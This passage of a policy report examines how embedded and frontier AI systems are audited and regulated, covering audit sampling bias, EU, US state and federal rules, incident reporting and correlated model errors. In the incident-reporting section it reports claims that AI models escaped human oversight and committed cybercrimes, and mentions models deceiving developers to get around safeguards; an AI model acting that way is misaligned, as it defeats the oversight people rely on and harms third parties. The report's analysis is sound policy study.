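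Amsterdam's experience is some evidence that failures among audited welfare systems don't come only from carelessness. It is a single case, though, and fraud is especially hard to predict because the records show only the fraud that investigators caught. The city's testing also worked as intended and found the problem during a pilot, whereas Michigan had used its program to accuse thousands of people before correcting it.

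### What insurance regulators ask

American insurance regulators have surveyed a large share of their industry, but in less depth. Sixteen states took part in a survey of health insurers that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) published in May 2025 (NAIC's *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025)). Of the 93 companies surveyed, 84% used AI (*2025 NAIC Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*). The NAIC told New York legislators that about 92% of health insurers and 88% of car insurers use AI or plan to.

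Some of these uses can affect a patient's treatment. At an August 2025 meeting of insurance regulators, a commenter said that about 68% of health insurers use or plan to use AI to review requests for prior authorisation, the approval a patient needs before the insurer will pay for certain care. The commenter also complained that insurers vary in how they test for bias, according to the minutes (NAIC, 2025).

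The NAIC reports that nearly 92% of the surveyed health insurers have principles for governing AI that follow its own. Insurers also say they test their models for bias and drift (a loss of accuracy over time). But a company can adopt principles without testing anything, and insurers' own statements don't show how many people their models wrongly refused. To check those statements, a regulator would have to see a model's decisions and what happened to the patients afterwards.

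State regulators planned a pilot programme for 2026 to examine how insurers use AI, despite heavy criticism from industry trade groups, according to Hilton (2025) in *NAIC’s 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*.

### How much of embedded AI anyone examines

The share of embedded systems that have been examined depends on what counts as an examination, and no single figure covers them all. If a deployer's own tests count, the share is fairly high in American hospitals, where more than half of those that use predictive AI say they have tested most of their models for accuracy and for bias. It may also be high among health insurers, though the evidence is weaker.

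Independent examinations with published results are much rarer. The 2026 sepsis study covered four of the 95 organisations that use Epic's new model, or about 4%. Wright and colleagues found audits from 5% of employers, and Gerchick and colleagues found them for about 2% of the Fortune 500. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant-tracking software, though the law may not cover much of it.

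Other systems are probably examined less often than these examples suggest, because the examples involve a famous medical product and a city that requires publication. A reasonable guess is that outsiders have published an examination of fewer than one in 20 embedded systems, counting each organisation's use of a product separately. That figure could easily be several times too high or too low, since nobody has a full list of the systems.

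Counting products instead of installations would give a higher share. A few suppliers each provide the same model to many hospitals, so one study can provide evidence about hundreds of sites. But the new sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across only four health systems, and the score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37. A hospital that copied another's alert threshold could miss many more patients than it expected.

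Public bodies don't always have a complete list of the AI tools they use either. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that a later state audit found New York City relies on its agencies to disclose their tools. The city says its latest annual report lists a record number of them. When Brookings examined the US federal inventory, most deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required risk information, so there may be no public evidence that even a listed system was tested.

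### Why audited systems are a biased sample

Auditors tend to examine systems they already suspect are faulty. Lawyers investigate after clients lose their benefits, and researchers may choose a product because its maker's figures look too good. The audited systems would probably have a high failure rate even if most other systems worked well. Voluntary publication has the opposite effect and makes systems look better than they are, because organisations with good results are more willing to share them.

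An example with invented figures shows how large both effects can be. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 systems have a serious fault, and that every audit correctly identifies whether a system is faulty.

| How a system enters the public record | Faulty | Sound | Share of the record that is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors follow suspicions and examine 20% of faulty systems and 2% of sound ones | 60 | 14 | 81% |
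| Owners publish audits of 2% of faulty systems and 10% of sound ones | 6 | 70 | 8% |
| Auditors draw 80 systems at random | About 24 | About 56 | About 30% |

The true rate is 30% in every row. A reader would conclude from the first record that embedded AI was mostly broken and from the second that it was mostly fine. The estimate from the random draw would typically be off by about five percentage points.

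Welfare scandals resemble the first row, and the hiring audits in New York probably resemble the second. Combining the two kinds of evidence would not cancel their biases, because nobody knows how strong either bias is.

### Complete and random samples

Some of the studies above used random samples or covered a whole group, but of employers, audits or patients rather than AI systems. Wright and colleagues chose employers at random, so they could estimate how many post audits but not how many tools discriminate. Gerchick and colleagues aimed to cover every published audit, which left out those that employers kept private. Wong and colleagues studied nearly all adult patients at four health systems over a set period. Their error rates are therefore reliable for those sites, but they did not choose the sites at random.

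The study of recalls among AI-enabled medical devices came closer to covering a class of systems. It found that about 6% of the devices had been recalled. That is far below the failure rates in famous audits, but a recall is a much weaker test than an audit, because Epic's original sepsis model could have missed two thirds of cases for years without anyone recalling it.

An audit of one system can still help in assessing others if it identifies the cause of a fault. The care-management score was biased because it used spending as a measure of illness. Any similar score that predicts spending is likely to have the same bias wherever Black patients get less care than equally sick White patients. An inspector could check for this fault by asking each supplier what its model predicts, which takes far less work than repeating the study. Michigan's AUC of 0.63 has no such wider use because it depended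 on that hospital's patients.

Audits also establish a minimum for the total harm, even if the systems audited are not representative. MIDAS's false accusations count toward that minimum however well other systems work. Critics can therefore show that embedded AI has done serious damage without knowing how common such failures are. They need a representative sample only to estimate what proportion of systems fail, or to claim that embedded systems as a group do more harm than chatbots.

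New York could obtain such a sample for hiring tools. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them in one place. The city could then pick some at random and have an examiner repeat the analysis with the employers' original data. It would also need to sample employers that say they are exempt, to find any that wrongly exempted themselves. All examiners would have to apply the same standard, because a random sample would not have resolved the disagreement between the city and the Comptroller over the 32 companies.

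A sample drawn from a list of current public-sector AI systems would miss those withdrawn after failing. The Dutch register still lists Smart Check, although Amsterdam has stopped using it. An auditor who sampled both current and retired entries could estimate how often governments adopt systems that turn out not to work, as well as how many faulty ones remain in use.

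## What laws and standards cover

New York City's hiring law covers one use of AI in one city. Broader rules apply either to models according to their capabilities, which in practice mostly means frontier models, or to uses such as hiring or lending, regardless of the type of AI. The EU's AI Act contains both kinds of rules, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains.

The table shows how some of the main rules stood on 5 December 2026.

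| Rule | Design | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Model | Document the model; for the most capable, assess risks and report incidents | In force since August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Model | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Model | Similar to California's | From 1 January 2027 |
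| Illinois, SB 315 | Model | Disclose risks; undergo independent audits | Signed by early July 2026 |
| Congress, three proposals | Model | Submit models for evaluation | Not law |
| EU, banned practices | Use | Stop nine uses of AI | Eight bans since February 2025, the ninth since 2 December 2026 |
| EU, high-risk systems | Use | Manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
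| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Use | Notify people, explain refusals, offer human review | From 1 January 2027 |
| California, automated-decision rules | Use | Notify people and, in many cases, let them opt out | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | Use | Avoid discriminatory AI in employment; notify workers | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| US federal agencies, high-impact uses | Use | Test, monitor and allow appeals | In force; agencies had until April 2026 to comply |

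These rows are a small selection of the 1,288 laws followed by AI Law Tracker, a compliance website for businesses, so counting them would prove little. The dates are more informative. The EU and California already enforce duties for frontier models, while the broadest rules on how private organisations use AI, in the EU, Colorado and California, do not yet apply.

### Rules for frontier models

California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, frontier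 laws are converging on safety frameworks of this kind. Illinois added a requirement for outside audits, according to NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026).

The EU's AI Act extends duties to smaller models. Most providers of general-purpose models must document them and give technical information to firms that build on them. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test those models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. These duties apply wherever the provider is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict its availability and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or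 €15 million, whichever is higher.

These laws do little about general-purpose models built into other products. If a medical software company builds a note-writing tool on a frontier model, they require the model's developer to assess catastrophic risks, but they don't require anyone to check whether the tool leaves out a patient's allergy. The EU does require the developer to tell the software company about the model's limits.

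The main proposals in Congress also concern frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that sets up evaluations and can block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is the strictest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

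The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released in June 2026, shows that frontier bills need not threaten rules on how AI is used. It would have overridden some state laws for three years, but the clause focused on state laws regulating model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It therefore threatened California's SB 53 more than Colorado's rules on lending and hiring. Its framework duties applied only to developers with revenue above $500 million, ArcaMax reported. Obernolte and Trahan then turned the draft's provisions on audits and transparency reports into the first version of FRONTIER, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

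The executive branch has acted ahead of Congress. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. They also write that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. There appears to be no comparable deadline for companies that sell scoring models to landlords or insurers.

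### Rules for particular uses

The EU's bans, the strictest AI rules in force in the table, mostly concern uses that predate chatbots. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists bans on social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and predicting that an individual will commit a crime, among others. The ninth ban targets newer generative tools that create sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse.

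A much larger group of systems counts as high-risk. The Commission's examples include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who can get a loan, and AI used in robot-assisted surgery. These resemble the embedded systems that critics say safety research neglects. The EU planned to regulate most of them from August 2026.

EU lawmakers then postponed the rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, a delay of 16 months. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved the start by a year, to 2 August 2028. The dates for general-purpose models' duties did not change. Providers of large language models have therefore had duties under the act since August 2025, 28 months before the postponed rules start for hiring software.

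The delay will also leave many existing systems exempt indefinitely, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin doesn't have to comply unless its design changes significantly. The exemption applies to the type and model rather than to each copy. If a supplier sells one copy of a hiring program in November 2027, it can keep selling the same program for years without meeting the new requirements, while a rival that launches in January 2028 has to comply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private lenders and employers could be using exempt systems well into the 2030s, since institutions often keep scoring models for many years.

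Two smaller changes narrow the rules further. A component that only assists users or improves efficiency no longer counts as having a safety function just because it is part of a regulated product, but it still counts if its failure would endanger people or property. A provider that judges a system on the high-risk list harmless enough to be exempt from the duties must still register it, but no longer has to summarise its reasons. Outsiders will find it harder to tell whether such decisions were right, as is already the case with the US Justice Department's identical justifications.

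The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities to enforce the rules, so the delay does not prove that EU lawmakers lost interest in narrow systems. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first one, on quality management, in October 2026. Some critics would have preferred lighter rules to a delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the delay only gave the EU more time.

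Colorado made a similar retreat. Its 2024 act would have been the first broad American law on AI in important decisions. Legislators delayed it and then, on 14 May 2026, repealed and replaced it, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that the state never implemented the old act and that the new one is narrower. AI Law Tracker has mistakenly listed the repealed act as due to take effect on 1 January 2027, which is the start date of its replacement.

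The new law still covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care and public benefits, according to *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026). An organisation that uses an automated system in such a decision must tell people beforehand. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's part in it, and to say how the person can ask for a human review. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or an account. Individuals can't sue under the law. The attorney general enforces it and, until 2030, must usually give an offender 60 days to fix the problem.

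Much will depend on how strongly a system must influence a decision before the law applies. Colorado's law applies if the output "materially influences" a decision, which can include ranking or scoring people. In August the attorney general's office published draft rules with a low and a high threshold and asked for comments. The "principal basis" test that American federal agencies apply is probably narrower. A program that decides which benefit claims an official reads first could easily meet Colorado's test but not the federal one.

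California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day, but they apply only to businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy act. That leaves out government agencies and most non-profit organisations, including many hospitals.

The federal rules for high-impact uses required civilian agencies, by April 2026, to test and monitor such systems, train staff and give people a way to appeal, or else stop using the systems unless an official granted a waiver. FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way* reports that the category still includes medical devices, biometric identification and critical infrastructure, as it did under President Biden, but that its examples no longer include election integrity or the imitation of a person's voice or likeness without consent. These rules have already taken effect, unlike the EU and Colorado rules, but they don't apply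 to private companies or state governments.

### Who has to report an incident

Three laws impose four duties to report AI incidents as such. Mengesha and colleagues describe them as narrow and fragmented.

| | EU, Article 55 | EU, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
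| To whom | The EU's AI Office | National authorities | The state's emergency office | The state |
| What counts as serious | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | The same | Catastrophic harm, some security breaches, some losses of control | Broadly the same as California |
| Time limit | Without undue delay | 15 days, less for deaths and critical infrastructure | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
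| Does the public see reports? | No duty to publish | No duty to publish | No, only an anonymised annual summary from 2027 | No duty to publish |
| Working now? | Yes | Hardly | Yes | From 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 has formally applied since August 2026, because the postponement covers only the first three sections of the act's third chapter and Article 73 is in a later chapter. But the postponed sections contain the rules on which systems are high-risk and the deployer's duty to pass on what it observes, so it is hard to say whom Article 73 binds until December 2027. The exemption for existing systems seems to cover reporting too, so a hiring program exempt from the other duties would also be exempt from this one.

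Mengesha and colleagues say the EU definition excludes a number of events that most people would call serious. For example, a scoring error that leads lenders to refuse loans to a thousand families might not count unless it also broke a law that protects fundamental rights.

California's SB 53 can miss even incidents involving frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told senators in a September letter that AI models had recently escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. SB 53 treats a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. That clause would not cover a model that broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody, though a separate clause on models that deceive their developers to get around safeguards might.

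Secrecy hinders risk estimates almost as much as narrow scope does. A regulator that receives 200 reports can investigate each one, but researchers can't calculate a rate from reports they never see. The American vehicle and medical-device registers are useful mainly because they are public. Neither of the EU's two reporting duties includes a mandate to combine its reports with the other's, so even officials may not see all the reports together.

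### Systems that no scheme covers

Most deployed AI falls under none of these four duties. Mengesha and colleagues found in May 2026 that no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports, which left "the vast majority of global AI deployments" outside any such scheme. Several cases discussed earlier would still go unreported today unless a sector regulator asked for a report.

A US state benefits office that falsely accused 20,000 people of fraud, as Michigan's did, would not have to file an AI incident report with anyone. The same is true of American lenders, landlords and insurers, and of hospitals whose prediction tools the FDA does not regulate as devices. In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act would require a report if a benefits model like the Dutch one breached fundamental rights, but the operators of a model already in use might have until 2030 to comply.

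The laws also leave out some harms from famous chatbots. Nearly all of the millions of harmful conversations about suicide that Mengesha and colleagues estimated would fall outside SB 53 and RAISE, because a single death does not meet those laws' definition of a catastrophe and the developer did not lose control of the model. In the EU, a death that a chatbot led to could be reportable under Article 55, but a conversation that made someone feel worse almost certainly would not be. Whether a harm is reportable therefore depends as much on its severity and where it happens as on whether the system is general-purpose or narrow.

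A farm advice service built on an OpenAI model has the least coverage. It is not a frontier model, so the model developer's duties don't extend to it, and it isn't on the EU's high-risk list.

Colorado's law could provide some information about embedded systems without any duty to report. In the invented example of 10,000 wrongly refused loans, most applicants never learned that a model was responsible. A notice and an explanation would tell all of them. Deployers also have to keep records, and some applicants will ask for a human review. If the attorney general asked a random sample of lenders how many reviews had reversed the original decision, Colorado would have a rough error rate for systems that rarely appear in incident databases. The reversal rate would overstate the error rate among all refusals, because applicants who ask for a review are more likely to have a good case. It would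 still be a far better starting point than news reports.

### Older rules for narrow systems

Older laws already cover some narrow AI systems, so the claim that lawmakers neglect these systems looks weaker. American lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, whether a person or a neural network decided. Employment discrimination law applies to hiring software. The FDA authorises many medical devices that contain AI, and the US road-safety agency can make a robotaxi company recall its software. The Dutch data protection authority found the tax office's use of nationality unlawful in 2020, years before the AI Act existed. US states are also adding rules for single sectors. *Dozens of New Colorado Laws Went Into Effect Yesterday* (Wilson, 2026) mentions a law on AI in health care settings that took effect on 12 August 2026.

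The EU now relies more on existing product law. Its July regulation moved AI in industrial machines out of the AI Act's main regime and into machinery law, under which the Commission must write equivalent requirements by August 2028, including one on incident reports. The Commission can also drop AI Act duties for medical devices and other products where existing product law protects people equally well. Counting only "AI laws" would make these changes look like a loss of coverage, although the protection may be much the same.

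Ziosi and colleagues give two examples of international technical standards that were also written mainly with narrow systems in mind: ISO/IEC 23894, on managing AI risk, and ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation. Both date from 2023. Medical devices have had their own general risk-management standard since well before then.

Frontier models fit these standards poorly, partly because risk assessment under the standards starts from what a system is for, who will use it and in what setting. The supplier of a sepsis alert can answer those questions in a paragraph, but the developer of a model that a billion people use for anything they like cannot. That leaves little basis for the later steps, such as listing what could go wrong and deciding how much risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues add that the practices AI companies have developed often fit badly with established risk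 management and may even undermine it. They say that scientists have yet to agree on how to handle some problems, and that companies don't apply the settled methods that exist for others.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI by use and had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council and the European Parliament added one during negotiations, and CSIS recalls that the EU "scrambled" to cover generative models. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models, so providers rely on a code of practice, which does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that harmonised standards would. On this evidence, frontier AI was a real gap in the rules, and some of the recent legislation is filling it.

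A rule for narrow systems does not guarantee that anyone follows it. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, and staff at a benefits office may never have heard of them. Oversight also varies by sector. Banks, carmakers and device manufacturers have specialised supervisors with inspectors, while state welfare offices and landlords who buy tenant-screening scores mostly answer to courts, which act only after someone sues. Above all, older laws rarely produce data about AI. A lender's refusal letter protects the applicant a little, but it does not add to any count of how often the lender's model was wrong. The older rules therefore show that narrow AI is regulated, but they provide little evidence of how much harm it does.

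### Does frontier risk crowd out other concerns?

Some critics argue that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, call this the "distraction hypothesis". They tested whether it holds for the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*PNAS*, 2025).

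Hoes and Gilardi ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present effects on society, such as bias, or stressed its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then measured participants' concern about different risks. If the distraction hypothesis were right, the people who had read about catastrophe would have worried less about present harms.

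The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. In every case, participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones.

This is good evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis, that people have a fixed amount of worry and reading about extinction leaves less for other risks. Random assignment means that the headlines, not participants' prior opinions, explain the differences, and the sample was large enough to detect a sizeable drop in concern. But reading a few headlines is different from following the news for several years. The experiments also compared kinds of risk, not kinds of system. Someone who worries about immediate harms may be thinking of deepfakes and chatbots and know nothing about the score used to set their insurance premium.

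Survey respondents can be very worried about every risk at once, but legislatures and agencies have limited time and money. A committee that spends a day on frontier models can't spend that day on tenant screening, and an agency that hires a specialist in model evaluation has less money to hire an inspector of benefit systems. Priorities could therefore shift toward frontier models even if no voter's opinions changed. The experiments don't measure hearing time, staffing or budgets, so they can't rule this out.

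Legislators' record is mixed. In December 2025, Congress passed a defence act with provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, and a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on online harms to children, some of them from chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In the summer of 2026, 11 AI bills cleared committee in the House, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Floor time is so scarce that one bill could well displace another, but so far the delay has held up frontier bills along with the rest.

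US state laws offer some evidence that attention to frontier models does not crowd out rules on AI in use. Illinois has a law on AI in employment and a later one on frontier models, and California is about to have rules on both automated decisions and frontier developers. Colorado weakened its rules on automated decisions, but it has no frontier law that could have displaced them. In the EU, the rules for high-risk systems were delayed while the frontier rules stayed on schedule, as we would expect if crowding out had occurred. The official explanation, that standards and national authorities were not yet in place, is at least as plausible, but it leaves open why those were late.

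Advocacy groups may show the effect more clearly. Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen, which have long campaigned on consumer protection and government accountability, joined Americans for Responsible Innovation in signing the September letter to the Senate. They ask for binding safety standards and independent evaluations for advanced AI as a minimum. They list child safety in chatbots among other measures that deserve attention, but do not mention lending, hiring or public benefits. A letter about a frontier bill would naturally concentrate on frontier AI, and the groups also ask Congress to leave states free to go further, which would protect laws like Colorado's. Still, each group has only enough staff to run a limited number of campaigns at once.

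Budgets would be a better test than letters. A researcher could compare how many people the EU's AI Office and the national authorities have hired to supervise general-purpose models and high-risk systems, and find out where the posts came from. The older work lost nothing if governments created new posts for frontier work, but it lost staff if they moved inspectors over from product safety or data protection, whatever the public thinks about either risk.

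## Evidence that general models carry more risk than their number suggests

Extra attention to frontier models could be worthwhile even if it took inspectors away from benefit systems. If thousands of products run on a few models, an examiner who tests one model may learn something about every product built on it. A frontier model might also do far more damage in a single event than a narrow system could.

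### How many products share a model

Finance has some of the best figures on shared models. Cambridge Judge Business School found that 63% of the financial firms it surveyed run internal workflows on foundation models from outside suppliers. Of the firms, 76% used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's, so many used more than one. A serious fault in OpenAI's models could affect three quarters of these firms at once. But 75% of firms also used classical machine learning, usually models trained for one job, and tests of OpenAI's models don't cover those.

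Examining every foundation model, however thoroughly, would have missed most of the use cases in the Bank of England's 2024 survey, though foundation models' share has probably grown since. According to the Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, it planned to repeat the survey in 2026, and a group it set up with the Financial Conduct Authority is working on the risk of relying on a few model suppliers. That risk extends beyond foundation models. Most use cases in the 2024 survey were narrow, yet three companies accounted for 44% of the outside model providers that firms named.

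The US federal inventory shows another danger of depending on one supplier. GovExec counted 25 uses that name Anthropic's Claude, about a quarter of the number that run on Microsoft's Copilot. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's software. A dispute with one department therefore threatened Claude projects across the government, most of them at the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services.

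Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to trace such links across the industry in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They ran monthly web searches on 36 large model providers and used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 articles, press releases and other documents. Among the 1,204 companies with ties that involved AI models, the 10% with the most ties held about 85% of them. Some links are indirect. ByteDance, for example, got access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. A customer further down such a chain may not know whose model it is using.

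This map can't show how much of the AI in use depends on a few models. A search that starts from 36 model providers will mostly find documents about those providers, and a hospital supplier whose risk score uses regression will rarely appear. Cen and colleagues warn that this skews their rankings. They also count relationships, so a small pilot project can count as much as a contract that serves millions of people.

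Model development looks less concentrated by other measures. *Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* (2026) gives a concentration index of about 490 for the organisations that produced frontier models in 2025. A monopoly would score 10,000, and 20 developers of equal size would score 500. Of the 164 models in the paper's sample, Chinese organisations released 79 and American ones 68. But these measures give a model that nobody adopts the same weight as the one behind ChatGPT. Products that run on different models may also depend on the same cloud company, since three companies hold 63% of the cloud market.

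### When every system fails the same person

If many employers use the same screening program, they may all reject an applicant whom it misjudges. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that such a monoculture can also hurt employers, because their decisions can get worse overall even when the shared program is more accurate than the methods it replaced.

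Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, gave the harm to applicants a name, outcome homogenisation, and a way to measure it:

homogenisation = share of people whom every system fails ÷ share expected if the systems failed independently

Suppose three employers' programs each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, 0.8% of good applicants (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) are rejected by all three. If the programs always make the same errors, 20% are rejected by all three, which is 25 times as many, so the measure equals 25. An auditor who checked each program separately would find the same 20% error rate in both cases.

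*Picking on the Same Person* also tested whether sharing training data or a foundation model makes models fail the same people. Models trained on exactly the same records, such as German credit contracts, usually failed more of the same people than models trained on different records from the same source, although their average accuracy was nearly identical. Results for foundation models were mixed. In tests on photographs, models built on a shared foundation model failed together less often than models trained from scratch, which surprised the researchers. In tests on text, failures coincided most when developers left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of it. How companies adapt a shared model can therefore matter as much as whether they share one.

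Commercial AI systems fail together more often than chance would predict. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared products from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon that recognised speech, read facial expressions or judged the tone of a text. It covered three products for each task and 11 datasets in total. In every dataset, all three products failed on the same cases more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

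*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to recognise people who played like the employer's current staff. The company reused each applicant's results for 330 days, so one poor performance could hurt someone's applications to several employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

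Language models could have a similar effect if employers used them to rank applicants. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which up to 20 firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants.

| Setting | Failed or rejected by every system | Expected if independent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
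| Three products recognising spoken digits | 12.9% | 2.7% | Toups and colleagues |
| Three products reading facial expressions, one dataset | 15.2% | 3.8% | Toups and colleagues |
| Applicants to four positions screened by pymetrics | 10% | About 3% | *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* |
| Simulated applicants to 20 firms | About 20% | 0.3% | Kim and colleagues |

The expected figures come from multiplying the systems' failure or rejection rates together. The pymetrics figure is rough because it applies the average rejection rate of 41.8% to every position. Blanket rejections also exceeded the number expected by chance in a more careful calculation that used each position's own rate.

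Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for every job they tried, but by the software's own standard they were suitable for others, though they had no way of knowing which. When pymetrics ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant passed at least 52. In an earlier experiment, economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, which probably had few screening vendors in common. The invented applicants were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as would be expected if each firm had decided independently.

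This is good evidence that a shared vendor can harm the same people repeatedly. It is weaker evidence for concentrating on frontier models, because pymetrics's software and the products that Toups and colleagues examined were narrow. By May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used algorithms from HireVue, another hiring vendor. A regulator worried about shared dependence would have reason to examine a company like HireVue before many less popular general-purpose models.

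Human experts also make the same mistakes as each other. When Toups and colleagues compared dermatologists with AI models on photographs of skin conditions, the dermatologists' results were even more alike than the models'. Shared rankings can also help some job applicants. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues where each firm could hire only one person, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if every firm used the same model, because strong candidates received several offers and could choose.

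### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Kim and colleagues also compared language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models on Helm, a public leaderboard, both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even when the models came from different companies.

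If this is right, evaluators who test one leading model also learn something about its rivals, and a company that switches supplier gains less protection than it might expect. It also makes the common practice of using one model to grade another less reliable. In the same study, models used as judges inflated the scores of weaker models because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake themselves.

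*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), a later paper that shares an author with the earlier study, partly undermines the finding. It points out that models can agree simply because some questions are hard. Suppose one of three wrong options is tempting, so that any model that errs picks it 75% of the time and each of the others 12.5% of the time. Two unrelated models would then give the same wrong answer to 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59% of the questions they both get wrong, almost exactly the figure from Helm.

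When Jo and colleagues allowed for question difficulty in the data from the same leaderboards, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. But this correction can hide a real problem, because questions that fall in a blind spot shared by every model in the sample will look hard. The team found almost no excess agreement among OpenAI's models when it analysed them alone, but found some among those same models when it added other companies' models to the analysis. The researchers conclude that they can't tell from these data which explanation is correct.

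A person who gets a wrong answer from every chatbot may not care why, but the remedy depends on the cause. Using a wider range of models would help if the models fail together because of how companies build them, but not if the cases are hard for any model.

The evidence for shared errors is much clearer among copies of one model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested groups of ten AI agents that made predictions using the same model. Their errors overlapped so much that ten agents were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they were right 68% of the time, no better than a single agent at 70%. The test had only 50 questions and used open models, so the exact numbers may not apply to commercial products.

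Sharing a model does not by itself increase the expected number of failures. Suppose that 1,000 products each have a 1% chance of developing a serious fault this year. The expected number of faulty products is ten, whether they run on one model or on 1,000 independent ones. With independent models, the actual number would almost certainly fall between 1 and 25. If all the products inherit their faults from a single model, none would be faulty in 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 would be faulty in the remaining year. Regulators and courts might manage ten faulty products a year but struggle with 1,000 at once. Sharing a model therefore matters mainly because it makes very large failures possible, and because examining that model once might replace 1,000 separate examinations.

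### Do tests of a model predict results in use?

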